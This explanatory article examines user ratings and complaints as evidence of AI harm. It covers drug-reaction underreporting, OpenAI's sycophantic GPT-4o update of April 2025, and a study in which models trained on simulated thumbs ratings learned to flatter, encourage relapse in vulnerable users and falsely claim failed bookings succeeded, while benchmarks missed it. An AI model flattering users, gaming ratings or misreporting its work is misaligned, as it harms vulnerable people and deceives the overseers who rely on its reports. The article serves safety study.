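# User feedback and complaints as evidence about AI safety

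## How user feedback reaches a developer, and what is lost on the way

User feedback is anything users send back about a product, such as a rating, a report filed inside the app, a message to customer support, a complaint to a regulator, or a post on social media. Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude collect a great deal of it, mostly to find faults and to learn which version of a product people prefer. Developers and officials are also tempted to treat it as a measure of safety, reasoning that few complaints mean little harm. That inference holds only if people who are harmed by a product usually say so.

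### What users send back

A thumbs rating is a user's one-click approval or disapproval of an AI answer, which the developer can store with the conversation that led up to it. But it gives no reason, and few users leave ratings. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's own programmers use. The 372 programmers in the sample produced about 36,000 turns of conversation and rated about 200 of them, or 0.6%. A rating also records only the user's opinion of the answer. As Nam and colleagues point out, a user can be frustrated by a correct answer that he does not understand, or happy with one that is subtly wrong.

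The users who leave ratings are also unrepresentative. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, reports a positivity rate (the share of thumbs ratings that are thumbs-up) of 75.7% for October 2024. It warns that raters select themselves and that such figures should not be compared directly with rates from general traffic. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) cite a commercial system whose quality was 34% according to user ratings and 83% according to a corrected estimate. Both figures come from an earlier filing on their own method, so they deserve some caution. Still, satisfied users dominated the ratings in one case and dissatisfied users in the other, so a rule of thumb from one product should not be assumed to hold for another.

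An in-product report, where the user flags an answer and picks a category or types a sentence, gives the developer some detail about what went wrong. But it covers only faults that fit the form, reported by users who found the button. People who write to support usually want something, such as a refund or access to a locked account, and someone who wants nothing has little reason to write. A complaint to a regulator may describe consequences that no log contains, like lost money or a hospital stay, but it can arrive weeks later and without the conversation. Public posts are the fastest route, though striking ones spread furthest. Sometimes enough users post about the same problem that the developer notices it. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), a position paper that argues for standing channels through which users can report harm from a particular AI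 system, describes a fault that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, noticed this way.

The developer also logs usage figures, such as how often people open the app, how long they stay, and whether they come back. Users do not send these figures as feedback, but companies often treat them as a judgment of the product. Nam and colleagues call retention a lagging signal, which can show that a user was dissatisfied but not why. Developers in their sample who had written more negative messages were slightly less likely to return in the following weeks (a weak correlation of 0.15). A harm that makes people use a product more would raise retention and so look like an improvement.

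Unlike user feedback, a structured evaluation is a planned test with chosen inputs, a stated measure and a known number of trials. Suppose a developer asks a model 1,000 questions about drug doses and pharmacists mark 30 of the answers as dangerous. That is a rate of 3%, and anyone can calculate the margin of error. User feedback might reveal some of those 30 answers, but without the total number of answers or a pharmacist's assessment. Morandi and Viswanathan note that live conversations, unlike test questions, don't come with known answers. But evaluators test only what they thought of testing, and the best argument for listening to users is that they bring situations nobody planned for.

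Both kinds of evidence can go into a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writers break the overall claim into smaller ones and attach evidence to each, so that a reviewer can see where the argument might fail. Feedback might support a claim about how the system behaves after release, for instance that an assistant causes serious harm in fewer than one conversation in a million. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends the method for the most capable AI models but leaves open when and how developers should update a case once the system is in use.

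### The reporting chain

Several things have to go right before a harm becomes a report that anyone can use. Somebody has to notice the harm. They have to trace it to the product, which is easy when a chatbot insults them and hard when they made a bad decision in March on advice they read in January. They have to report it. The organisation that receives the report has to record it without stripping out the details, and someone who can act on it has to read it. These steps make up the reporting chain, and for the part that depends on users the arithmetic is simple:

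**expected reports = uses × harm rate × share noticed × share traced to the product × share reported**

Each share applies to the harms left after the previous step. In a hypothetical example, an assistant handles 10 million conversations and does harm in 1 of every 10,000, for a total of 1,000 harms. Users notice 20% of them (200), trace half of those to the assistant (100), and report 2% of the ones they trace, so the developer receives two reports.

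A developer who divided two reports by 10 million conversations would estimate one harm in 5 million, which is within the one-in-a-million limit of the imaginary safety case above. The true rate is 500 times that estimate and 100 times the limit. This developer at least has a denominator, the number of uses or users needed to turn a count of reports into a rate, while regulators and journalists often have only the two reports.

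The trouble with the formula is that it does not run backwards. Two reports would also arrive if the assistant did harm ten times as often and users reported a tenth as much. If the count rises to four next month, the harm rate may have doubled, or the developer may have moved the report button somewhere more visible. Without outside knowledge of the three shares, the count does not settle which. (It also leaves out reports of harms that the product did not cause, which come on top.)

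Morandi and Viswanathan found the same problem with thumbs ratings. They took a public collection of AI answers, used GPT-4's scores as a stand-in for true quality, and simulated users who were more likely to rate some answers than others. The plain average of the simulated ratings missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical correction alone still missed by 22 to 33 points, because many combinations of quality and response rate produce the same counts. The error shrank to between 4 and 13 points only when the researchers added rough knowledge of how often users click and how far thumbs-down outnumber thumbs-up. A developer can get both facts from the feedback channel, but no log records the share of harms that users notice, so the missing information is much harder to get for safety.

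Reports can also be ignored after they arrive. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI companion apps, one participant described support channels, community forums and direct contact with the developer as ways of being dismissed. That is one person's account, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also includes the handling of reports among the conditions for adverse-event reporting to work. Agencies need enough staff to review reports, and the reports need to reach someone with the relevant expertise. The report suggests that a system could require developers to report while keeping reporting voluntary for users.

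### Medicines, where researchers have counted the missing reports

Researchers have measured underreporting for medicines. In many countries, doctors, nurses, pharmacists and patients can voluntarily report suspected adverse drug reactions to a national centre. To learn how many reactions go unreported, researchers need a second count that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report. They choose a group of patients, such as everyone admitted to certain wards over certain months, look systematically for reactions, and check how many of the reactions they found had been reported to the centre.

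Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies of underreporting from 12 countries. In the median study, the reporting system had missed 94% of the reactions found by intensive data collection. The middle half of the results ran from 82% to 98%, which is too wide a range to support a single correction factor. Underreporting of 82% implies multiplying the number of reports by between 5 and 6, the median implies about 17, and 98% implies 50, so an official who picked the wrong factor could be off by almost a factor of ten.

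Even serious adverse drug reactions often go unreported. In five general-practice studies, median underreporting was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, it was still 95% for serious reactions. Across 19 studies that each looked at a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, the median was 85%. The review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian count of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets. Of 674 episodes over six years, 4% reached the national monitoring programme. The same review describes an Australian hospital where staff had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions. An outsider who sees only the reports cannot tell whether they came from a hospital that reports most reactions or one that reports few.

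The second count is imperfect too, because its result depends on how hard people look. *The epidemiology of drug-related hospital admissions in paediatrics* compares studies of children admitted to hospital because of drugs. In studies with intensive monitoring, a median of 4.9% of admissions were drug-related; three studies that relied on routine monitoring found 1.0%, 0.4% and 0.2%. The studies covered different hospitals and children, so part of the gap may reflect a real difference in rates. Neither count includes reactions that even intensive monitoring misses, so the 94% doesn't account for them.

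When there is no common group of patients, researchers compare rates. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán et al., 2022) compares spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with reactions found in an active surveillance study per 10,000 daily doses used. Doses sold are only a proxy for doses taken. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* has the same problem because it divides reports by the number of people with prescriptions, and it states that the current extent of underreporting in Germany is unknown.

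Reviewers still explain why health professionals fail to report adverse drug reactions using a list of reasons that the British physician Inman drew up in 1976, later known as the "seven deadly sins". In *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) found "ignorance" in 56 of 65 studies, meaning mainly that clinicians did not know how to report or believed that only serious reactions counted. "Lethargy", which includes both lack of time and procrastination, appeared in 55 studies. Many studies also mentioned the belief that only safe drugs reach the market, the fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion, and doubt that anyone could establish the cause. On average, about 38% of respondents gave ignorance as a reason and 33% gave lethargy. These findings had changed little since the same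 group's 2009 review.

*Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* (Ishaqui, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 studies. Fear of blame or legal trouble appeared in 30 of them, and the absence of any reply to earlier reports appeared in 18. Most of this evidence comes from surveys in which clinicians described themselves, and few of the studies checked the answers against how often the clinicians actually reported. *Medical students as adverse drug event managers* gives more direct evidence of behaviour. Teams of students looked for reactions in patients and reported them to Lareb, the Dutch national centre. The treating doctors agreed that all of these reactions were worth reporting, but they had not reported them. Indifference to the purpose of reporting accounted for more than a fifth of the reasons they gave.

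Many patients do not know that they can report a drug's side effects. Across seven surveys reviewed by Al Dweik, Stacey and colleagues (2017) in *Factors affecting patient reporting of adverse drug reactions*, 75% of people did not know of a reporting system. Aslam, Abdul Majid and colleagues (2026), in *Strengthening pharmacovigilance through patient reporting*, list other obstacles, including uncertainty about whether the drug caused the symptom, complicated forms and the lack of any reply. In a small survey, *Barriers and enablers of adverse drug event reporting in South Africa*, 42 of 58 people who had not reported a side effect agreed that one reason was having read that their symptom was a known one. That is a sensible reason, but it means that people can report a harm less often because it is already well documented.

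These percentages do not transfer to chatbots. But chatbot users have no leaflet listing known side effects and no pharmacist to ask, so it would be surprising if a larger share of their problems reached the developer.

### Why more reports would not be enough

Underreporting is uneven, which makes it more damaging, because a developer who always heard about 2% of harms could still compare one month with the next. One cause of the unevenness is selection bias, the error that arises when people who respond differ from those who don't. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, found three studies in which education made a difference, and in all three, better-educated patients reported more.

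Some harms are nearly invisible to the person who suffers them. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 accounts that a support group, the Human Line Project, collected through a web form. Raters found signs of delusional beliefs in 102 of them. Someone with a delusion is unlikely to report a chatbot for agreeing with it, and 90 of the accounts came from relatives, partners or friends, including all four that described a suicide. Because people chose whether to submit an account, the sample can't be used to estimate how common these harms are. Many of the accounts also described intensive use, which would look like success on a usage chart.

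Users can also reward behaviour that is bad for them. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on improving chat models already in public use, reports that users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, amid the thanks and good-nights, where flattery is common. They often left early clarifying questions unrated. Training on these ratings can therefore teach a model to flatter users and ask fewer clarifying questions.

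A large number of reports can mislead, as can a lack of them. Publicity increases complaints even when harm has not risen, an effect known as notoriety bias, and people who want a product punished or protected can fabricate feedback.

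## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later because the updated model flattered people. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. OpenAI had released the update largely because users liked it.

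Most public information about the update comes from two accounts. OpenAI published its own explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The other account is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), for which the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. The two accounts agree on the outline but differ on a few important points.

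### How the training went wrong

OpenAI starts each update from a pre-trained model, which has learned to predict text from a very large collection of writing. It trains this model on examples of ideal answers and then applies reinforcement learning. In that stage, the model answers a prompt, a scoring system rates the answer, and training makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Each source of scores is called a reward signal. OpenAI combines several reward signals and considers, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave.

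The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had a sensible reason to add it, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations) and added fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

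Changes that are harmless one at a time can still do damage together, and some arithmetic shows how. OpenAI did not publish its formula or its weights, but a simple way to combine two signals is a weighted average:

**total reward = (1 − w) × primary score + w × thumbs score**

Suppose a user shows ChatGPT a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. On the primary signal alone, the candid answer scores higher. If thumbs ratings are added with a weight of 0.3, leaving 0.7 for the primary signal, the candid answer still leads by 0.71 to 0.69, so a team testing only that change would see nothing wrong. Now suppose another team's change raises the flattering answer's primary score to 0.65. That change alone is also harmless, because the candid answer still scores 0.8. But with both changes, the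 flattering answer leads by 0.725 to 0.71, and training starts to push the model towards flattery.

The numbers are invented, but OpenAI believes something similar happened. The combined changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the thumbs signal probably made the shift larger. OpenAI called this an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

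Employees gave a blunter account. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, teams reviewed the components of the update and found that the problem came from giving too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also describes heavier weights on user satisfaction, but it relies on OpenAI's post, so it isn't independent evidence. To determine how much the thumbs signal contributed, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without it, change nothing else and compare the results. Its account doesn't describe such a comparison. The thumbs signal probably contributed, but OpenAI did not say it was the only cause.

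It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs ratings was. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), published on 29 April, OpenAI said it already used thumbs feedback to teach its models, and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, in a longer account, it described the ratings as an additional signal introduced with this update. Both can be true if earlier updates used the ratings in some other form, but OpenAI did not explain the difference in that account.

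### The launch decision

Engineers had built many candidate versions of the update, and the few with the highest scores on intelligence and safety tests went to an A/B test, in which a company gives different users different versions of a product and compares how they respond. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of one candidate, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The second result mattered at OpenAI because the daily or weekly return rate had become an important measure of success there.

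The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, users' choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. But HH's training had already rewarded it for earning thumbs-up, and a model trained to please raters should do well on these measures whether or not its answers have improved. The test could confirm that HH had learned to please users, but it had little power to show that this was the wrong goal.

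OpenAI also had Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, try the model by hand in what the company calls a vibe check. A member of that team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH had felt off, doing too much to keep the conversation going and validating the user in over-the-top language.

Accounts differ on how clearly the team identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel specifically to discuss sycophancy. Perhaps staff discussed it there and nobody recorded it as a formal finding. If so, the warning did not get from the people who noticed the problem to the people who made the decision, and the last link of the reporting chain failed inside a single company.

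OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, so no structured evaluation could settle the matter. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users seeking help to do harm, and OpenAI also checked answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. It used tests of some other kinds of misbehaviour mainly to track progress. Yet the Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and researchers elsewhere knew how to measure it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed an evaluation in 2022. For a basic test, a tester could submit the same business plan many times, half the time as the user's own work and half as a stranger's, and count how often the verdict improves when the user claims authorship. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the company's candour about the gap and said he hoped it would now have a test for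 every goal in the Model Spec.

The people deciding whether to launch had good test scores and positive feedback from users who had tried the model, but a few of their colleagues had a bad feeling about it. OpenAI wrote that it launched because of the users' feedback, and it later called this the wrong call.

Expert testers complained that HH flattered people, which none of OpenAI's metrics measured. A higher return rate didn't refute this complaint, since users might have come back because of the flattery. OpenAI's decision to favor the metrics is understandable, because a manager can defend a measured user preference more easily than a colleague's unease, and expert testers are sometimes just attached to the old version. But OpenAI could have addressed the complaint by delaying the launch long enough to build a rough sycophancy test.

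### What exposed the problem

The rollout ran from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April. That Friday, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Complaints began right away. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's most vocal users hated the new version and complained that it gave them unearned praise and called them geniuses. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

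OpenAI spent two days watching early usage and other signals, including user feedback. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user's first message, to limit the damage while it prepared a full rollback. The rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours.

Ratings and return rates from the A/B test favoured HH, but within a few weeks public complaints led OpenAI to withdraw it. Nobody has published a study of why the two kinds of feedback disagreed, but several explanations are plausible.

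A thumbs rating concerns one answer. A single warm answer may be pleasant, and the problem becomes obvious only when ChatGPT praises everything the user types. OpenAI's first explanation supports this, since the company admitted it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. An A/B test also reduces many opinions to an average. If 55 users in 100 mildly prefer a new version, it wins, even if ten of the other 45 find it unbearable and are the ones who post about it on social media.

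People are also poor judges of praise for their own ideas. Someone with a bad business plan may give a thumbs-up to an answer that calls it promising, while a stranger who reads the same answer in a screenshot sees the flattery at once. When users posted HH's answers publicly, people whom the model had not flattered could read them.

Vocal users are not a reliable sample, and their posts did not show how often HH flattered people or how much harm it did. Later that year, some users objected to a replacement model because it validated them less, and a louder protest followed when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. The April complaints were credible because anyone could check them. The complainants had in effect given OpenAI a test it lacked, since a sceptical employee could type in a silly idea and read the answer.

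### The version that came back

The rollback left users with a model that was still sycophantic. OpenAI returned to a version from late March that employees called GG, which hundreds of millions of people a day would then use. After the episode Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back to an older version would have lost its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

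The complaints had exposed a sudden and ridiculous change, but they were much less effective at revealing a milder form of the same fault, which users had already lived with for a month. The pressure for an immediate withdrawal ended once HH was gone, and a company that took the end of the outcry as proof of safety would have been wrong again.

An earlier warning had come in March, when Altman and other executives received a wave of odd emails from people who felt they were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT. They wrote that it understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman passed the messages to colleagues and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the Times that this was how the company first noticed the new behaviour. A system that sorted emails by customer satisfaction would have classed these as positive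 feedback rather than as signs of a problem.

OpenAI had little other evidence. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These are only the cases that reporters found, so they don't show how common such crises were, and the Times did not tie each one to a particular version of the model. But the harm it describes continued through the spring and summer of 2025, and HH was in general use for less than a week, so HH alone cannot explain these crises, whatever part sycophancy played in them.

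### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

The most important promise in OpenAI's account is to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination (stating false things as fact), deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a release. This would apply even if the evidence for a problem were only rough measurements or qualitative judgments and A/B tests looked good. Under that rule, the Model Behavior team's unease could have stopped the release of HH.

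In making this promise, OpenAI did not say how many testers must object, how strongly, or who decides when they disagree with the product team. Expert testers will sometimes be wrong, so an automatic veto would sometimes block a good update. But without a rule for disagreements, OpenAI could again let favourable metrics override testers' concerns, as it did in April 2025.

OpenAI also said that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would improve its A/B tests. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to publish known limitations with every update, however small. For some releases, it would add an "alpha" phase to let interested users try a model early and send comments. These volunteers' approval would show little about how a model will affect the public, but they could still help find faults, because a fault that a tester can reproduce is real even if the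 person who found it is unlike most users.

Later models improved on this behaviour. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. That October, Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, worked with psychiatrists at Stanford University to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A laboratory at MIT that had earlier worked with OpenAI found a significant improvement in responses to simulated mental health crises, but weaker responses when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. These structured evaluations by outsiders are better evidence than a company's assurance, but they concern the models and cannot show whether OpenAI has ever kept its promise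 to block a launch that users liked.

The commercial pressure behind the April decision continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong described the company's aim as "healthy engagement" and said that it tracks whether users return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. Returning often does show that, but HH also had a higher return rate.

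### The states' lawsuits

Officials in the United States soon began asking whether OpenAI had wanted an agreeable product. In December 2025, a group of state attorneys general wrote to AI companies asking them to test models for sycophantic and delusional outputs before release and to keep safety decisions separate from efforts to raise revenue, California Insider reported. The following June, OpenAI received a multistate subpoena for records on how it keeps users engaged and details about sycophancy, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*.

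On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states coordinated, share the same counsel and filed complaints with large identical passages. The eight suits are therefore not independent findings. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. They also allege dangerous medical advice, encouragement of suicide and violence, and the collection of children's data.

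The states cite sycophancy as evidence of motive, alleging that some models' flattery and imitation of human emotion show that OpenAI was working to manipulate users and make them dependent. Arizona's complaint accuses OpenAI of concealing features that make ChatGPT "uniquely sycophantic" and of designing it to maximise the time people spend on it, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. Idaho's attorney general called the chatbot "designed to be overly agreeable" in a news release quoted in KIVI-TV's *OpenAI deceived parents about ChatGPT safety, Idaho lawsuit claims*. Oregon later sued over what it calls "sycophantic chatbots", according to Legal Reader's *Oregon Sues OpenAI for Endangering Child and Misleading Parents*. The states have yet to prove these allegations.

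OpenAI replied that it has built industry-leading protections for young users, that no system can be perfect, and that it will keep adding safeguards, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also said it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry rather than for one company. The quoted statement does not address the claim that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* adds that all the incidents in the complaints may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states answer that it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous.

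The events of April 2025 partly support both sides. OpenAI tracked how often people came back, chose the version they came back to, and had heard from its own staff that this version flattered them. But its written policy discouraged sycophancy, and it withdrew HH within days, which suggests that it did not want a flattering model. "Designed to be agreeable" can mean that someone deliberately built flattery into the product, or that the company kept selecting whatever users liked and flattery came with it. The public record of the April update fits the second description better. A court might not treat the difference as a defence, since the states' main charge is about what OpenAI told the public about safety.

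### Whether to train on ratings at all

The changes OpenAI listed in May 2025 did not include dropping thumbs ratings as a reward signal. The company held that the signal is often useful and that, in this case, OpenAI had misjudged the combination. On that view, the remedy is to balance the signals better, so that the others are strong enough to limit sycophancy, and to test that they do.

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, welcomed the company's openness but thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. If training on approval also teaches a model some way of winning approval other than sycophancy, a sycophancy test will not catch it, and a developer will find it only after somebody thinks to look.

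Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, went further and argued that reward should never come from users. He reasoned that models under heavy reinforcement learning tend to find shortcuts to a high score. A shortcut on a mathematics problem produces a bad proof, but a model scored on people's reactions learns to play on their feelings. Researchers can study that risk without exposing anyone to it by training models on ratings from simulated users.

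Lowe and OpenAI may disagree less than they seem to, because Lowe warned about the thumbs-up, while OpenAI defended the signal by pointing to the thumbs-down. A thumbs-down can direct a reviewer to an answer, and the reviewer can then decide whether it was wrong or merely unwelcome. When the thumbs-down is used directly as a reward signal, no reviewer makes that judgment. Someone who is told that his business plan is bad may well click thumbs-down, so training a model to avoid thumbs-downs can teach it to praise bad plans.

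## An experiment in training on simulated user ratings

Five months before OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to see what bad behavior they would learn (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). Other language models played the users, which let the researchers study conversations that would be hard to justify with real people, such as one with a drug user three days into an attempt to quit.

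The experiment centers on gameable users. A model can earn a thumbs-up from these users by doing something harmful, such as endorsing a bad plan or lying about a mistake. The researchers first trained models on ratings from users who were all gameable, and then from groups in which very few were.

### How the training worked

Most of the experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of the test situations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations. Training then repeated these steps:

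1. The current model talks to simulated users, each starting from a fresh situation.
2. A second language model takes the user's point of view and rates each answer from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The rest drop out.
4. The model trains on these examples once, using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO).
5. The updated model goes back to step 1, until the ratings stop rising.

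KTO suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because it can learn from single answers, whereas many preference-training methods compare two answers to the same question. For each rated answer, KTO compares the model's probability of producing it with that of a reference copy of the model, then makes liked answers more likely and disliked ones less likely. The adjustment shrinks as the gap between the two copies grows, an idea borrowed from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who studied how people weigh gains and losses.

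The model arrives at harmful answers by chance. Some of its answers are more indulgent than others, and those earn better ratings, so the next round starts from a slightly more indulgent model. Williams and colleagues were surprised that this took only a few rounds, since the behaviour with the highest ratings often contradicted the model's safety training. They then examined the version with the highest ratings, which a developer would probably release.

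### What the models learned

In the therapy setting, a user tells a chatbot therapist about a problem such as gambling, drinking or theft, and hopes to hear that giving in is fine. The trained model gave that reassurance. In one example, a pharmacist with a lottery habit considers taking medicines from work and selling them to pay for tickets. The model called this a temporary loan and advised her on how to avoid getting caught.

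In the action-advice setting, the simulated user is undecided about doing something harmful, such as taking up smoking. If he goes ahead, he has a good experience and rates the rest of the conversation more generously. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users took the harmful action much more often. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic.

The users in the political setting were liberal, conservative, socialist or alt-right. The model inferred the user's politics from the question and learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views. It was already fairly agreeable on politics before training, so the change was smaller.

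The booking setting is the most useful for judging ratings as evidence, because users in it can be misled without being gullible. Suppose a user asks for flights from San Francisco to Bali in June. The assistant queries the flight database, which returns an error. The user sees the chat but not the query or the error. The assistant can admit that the search failed, or it can claim that the flights are booked.

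The researchers had told the rating model that "The user doesn't like errors", so an honest answer tended to score badly. If an honest answer scores 3 and a lie scores 8 (invented figures), the lie is likely to become a thumbs-up example and the honest answer a thumbs-down example. The trained model learned to claim that bookings had succeeded, to talk users out of the trip, and to keep asking for details as though nothing had failed.

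The user reasonably rewards the lie, because he believes it and can't check it until later, perhaps at the airport. By then his thumbs-up is already in the training data. Carroll (2024) explains in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the experiment, that every user is gameable in this setting because none of them can see what the assistant did.

The researchers made it easy for the assistant to learn to lie. Their booking tool failed every time, and they told the assistant that users would not know about an error unless it mentioned one. Real tools mostly work, so we cannot infer from the experiment how often a commercial assistant would learn to lie in this way. But the incentive exists wherever an assistant does work that the user cannot see.

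### When only 2% of users reward harm

Presumably not everyone who talks to a chatbot therapist wants encouragement to relapse, so the researchers ran the therapy setting again with a mixture of users. Most now preferred answers that discouraged the harmful behaviour, but a minority still rewarded answers that approved of it. Each user came with a short profile, like the notes an assistant with a memory might keep. The profiles of this gameable minority included traits such as heavy dependence on the chatbot's advice.

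Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged them to do harmful things, while behaving properly with the other 98%. To compare responses from a model trained with 10% gameable users, the researchers wrote two profiles of a restaurant owner addicted to methamphetamine. They changed only his character traits and kept his message the same. The model told him to take the drug when his profile gave him a dependent personality, and suggested exercise or meditation when given the other profile.

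A profile that calls someone gullible makes them easy to identify, so the researchers tried weaker hints and made half the users gameable. In one version, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target the gameable users faster than before. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to use the rest of the conversation to tell them apart. It made more mistakes in this version, where 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, as were 20% of those with everyone else.

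An average satisfaction score hardly registers such a change. In this made-up example, ratings run from 1 to 10:

| How the model behaves | Rating from the 98% | Rating from the 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible answers for everyone | 8 | 3 | 7.90 |
| Harmful answers for the 2% only | 8 | 9 | 8.02 |
| Harmful answers for everyone | 2 | 9 | 2.14 |

A developer would notice the collapse in the bottom row at once. But if the model harms only the vulnerable 2%, the average rises by 0.12, which looks like a small improvement. Breaking the ratings down by type of user would be even more misleading, because the vulnerable group's satisfaction has tripled. These users are also unlikely to complain, since they got the answer they wanted. Finding the harmful conversations by reading at random would be slow, because if one conversation in 100 resembles therapy, only one in 5,000 is harmful.

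In a forum post with the same title as the paper, the team argues that the number of gameable ratings may matter more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up less than 5% of its training data. By the same reasoning, a service that collects a million ratings a month would get 20,000 from a 2% minority, which might be plenty to learn from. The researchers did not test how few ratings would be enough, though they saw little sign of the effect fading as the minority shrank.

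### Tests and safeguards that missed the problem

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. One sycophancy test measures how far a model's accuracy on quiz questions falls when the prompt includes a remark such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. Another resembles the business-plan test that OpenAI could have run on GPT-4o, but uses poems and arguments instead of business plans. The toxicity test has the model finish sentences and scores the results for offensive language.

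The scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference from the original model. The action-advice model became less sycophantic on these tests while its advice got worse. This is probably because the test questions contain none of the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. One of the researchers, replying to a reader of the forum post, guessed that the scores would be much worse if the gameable users' traits were added to the test questions.

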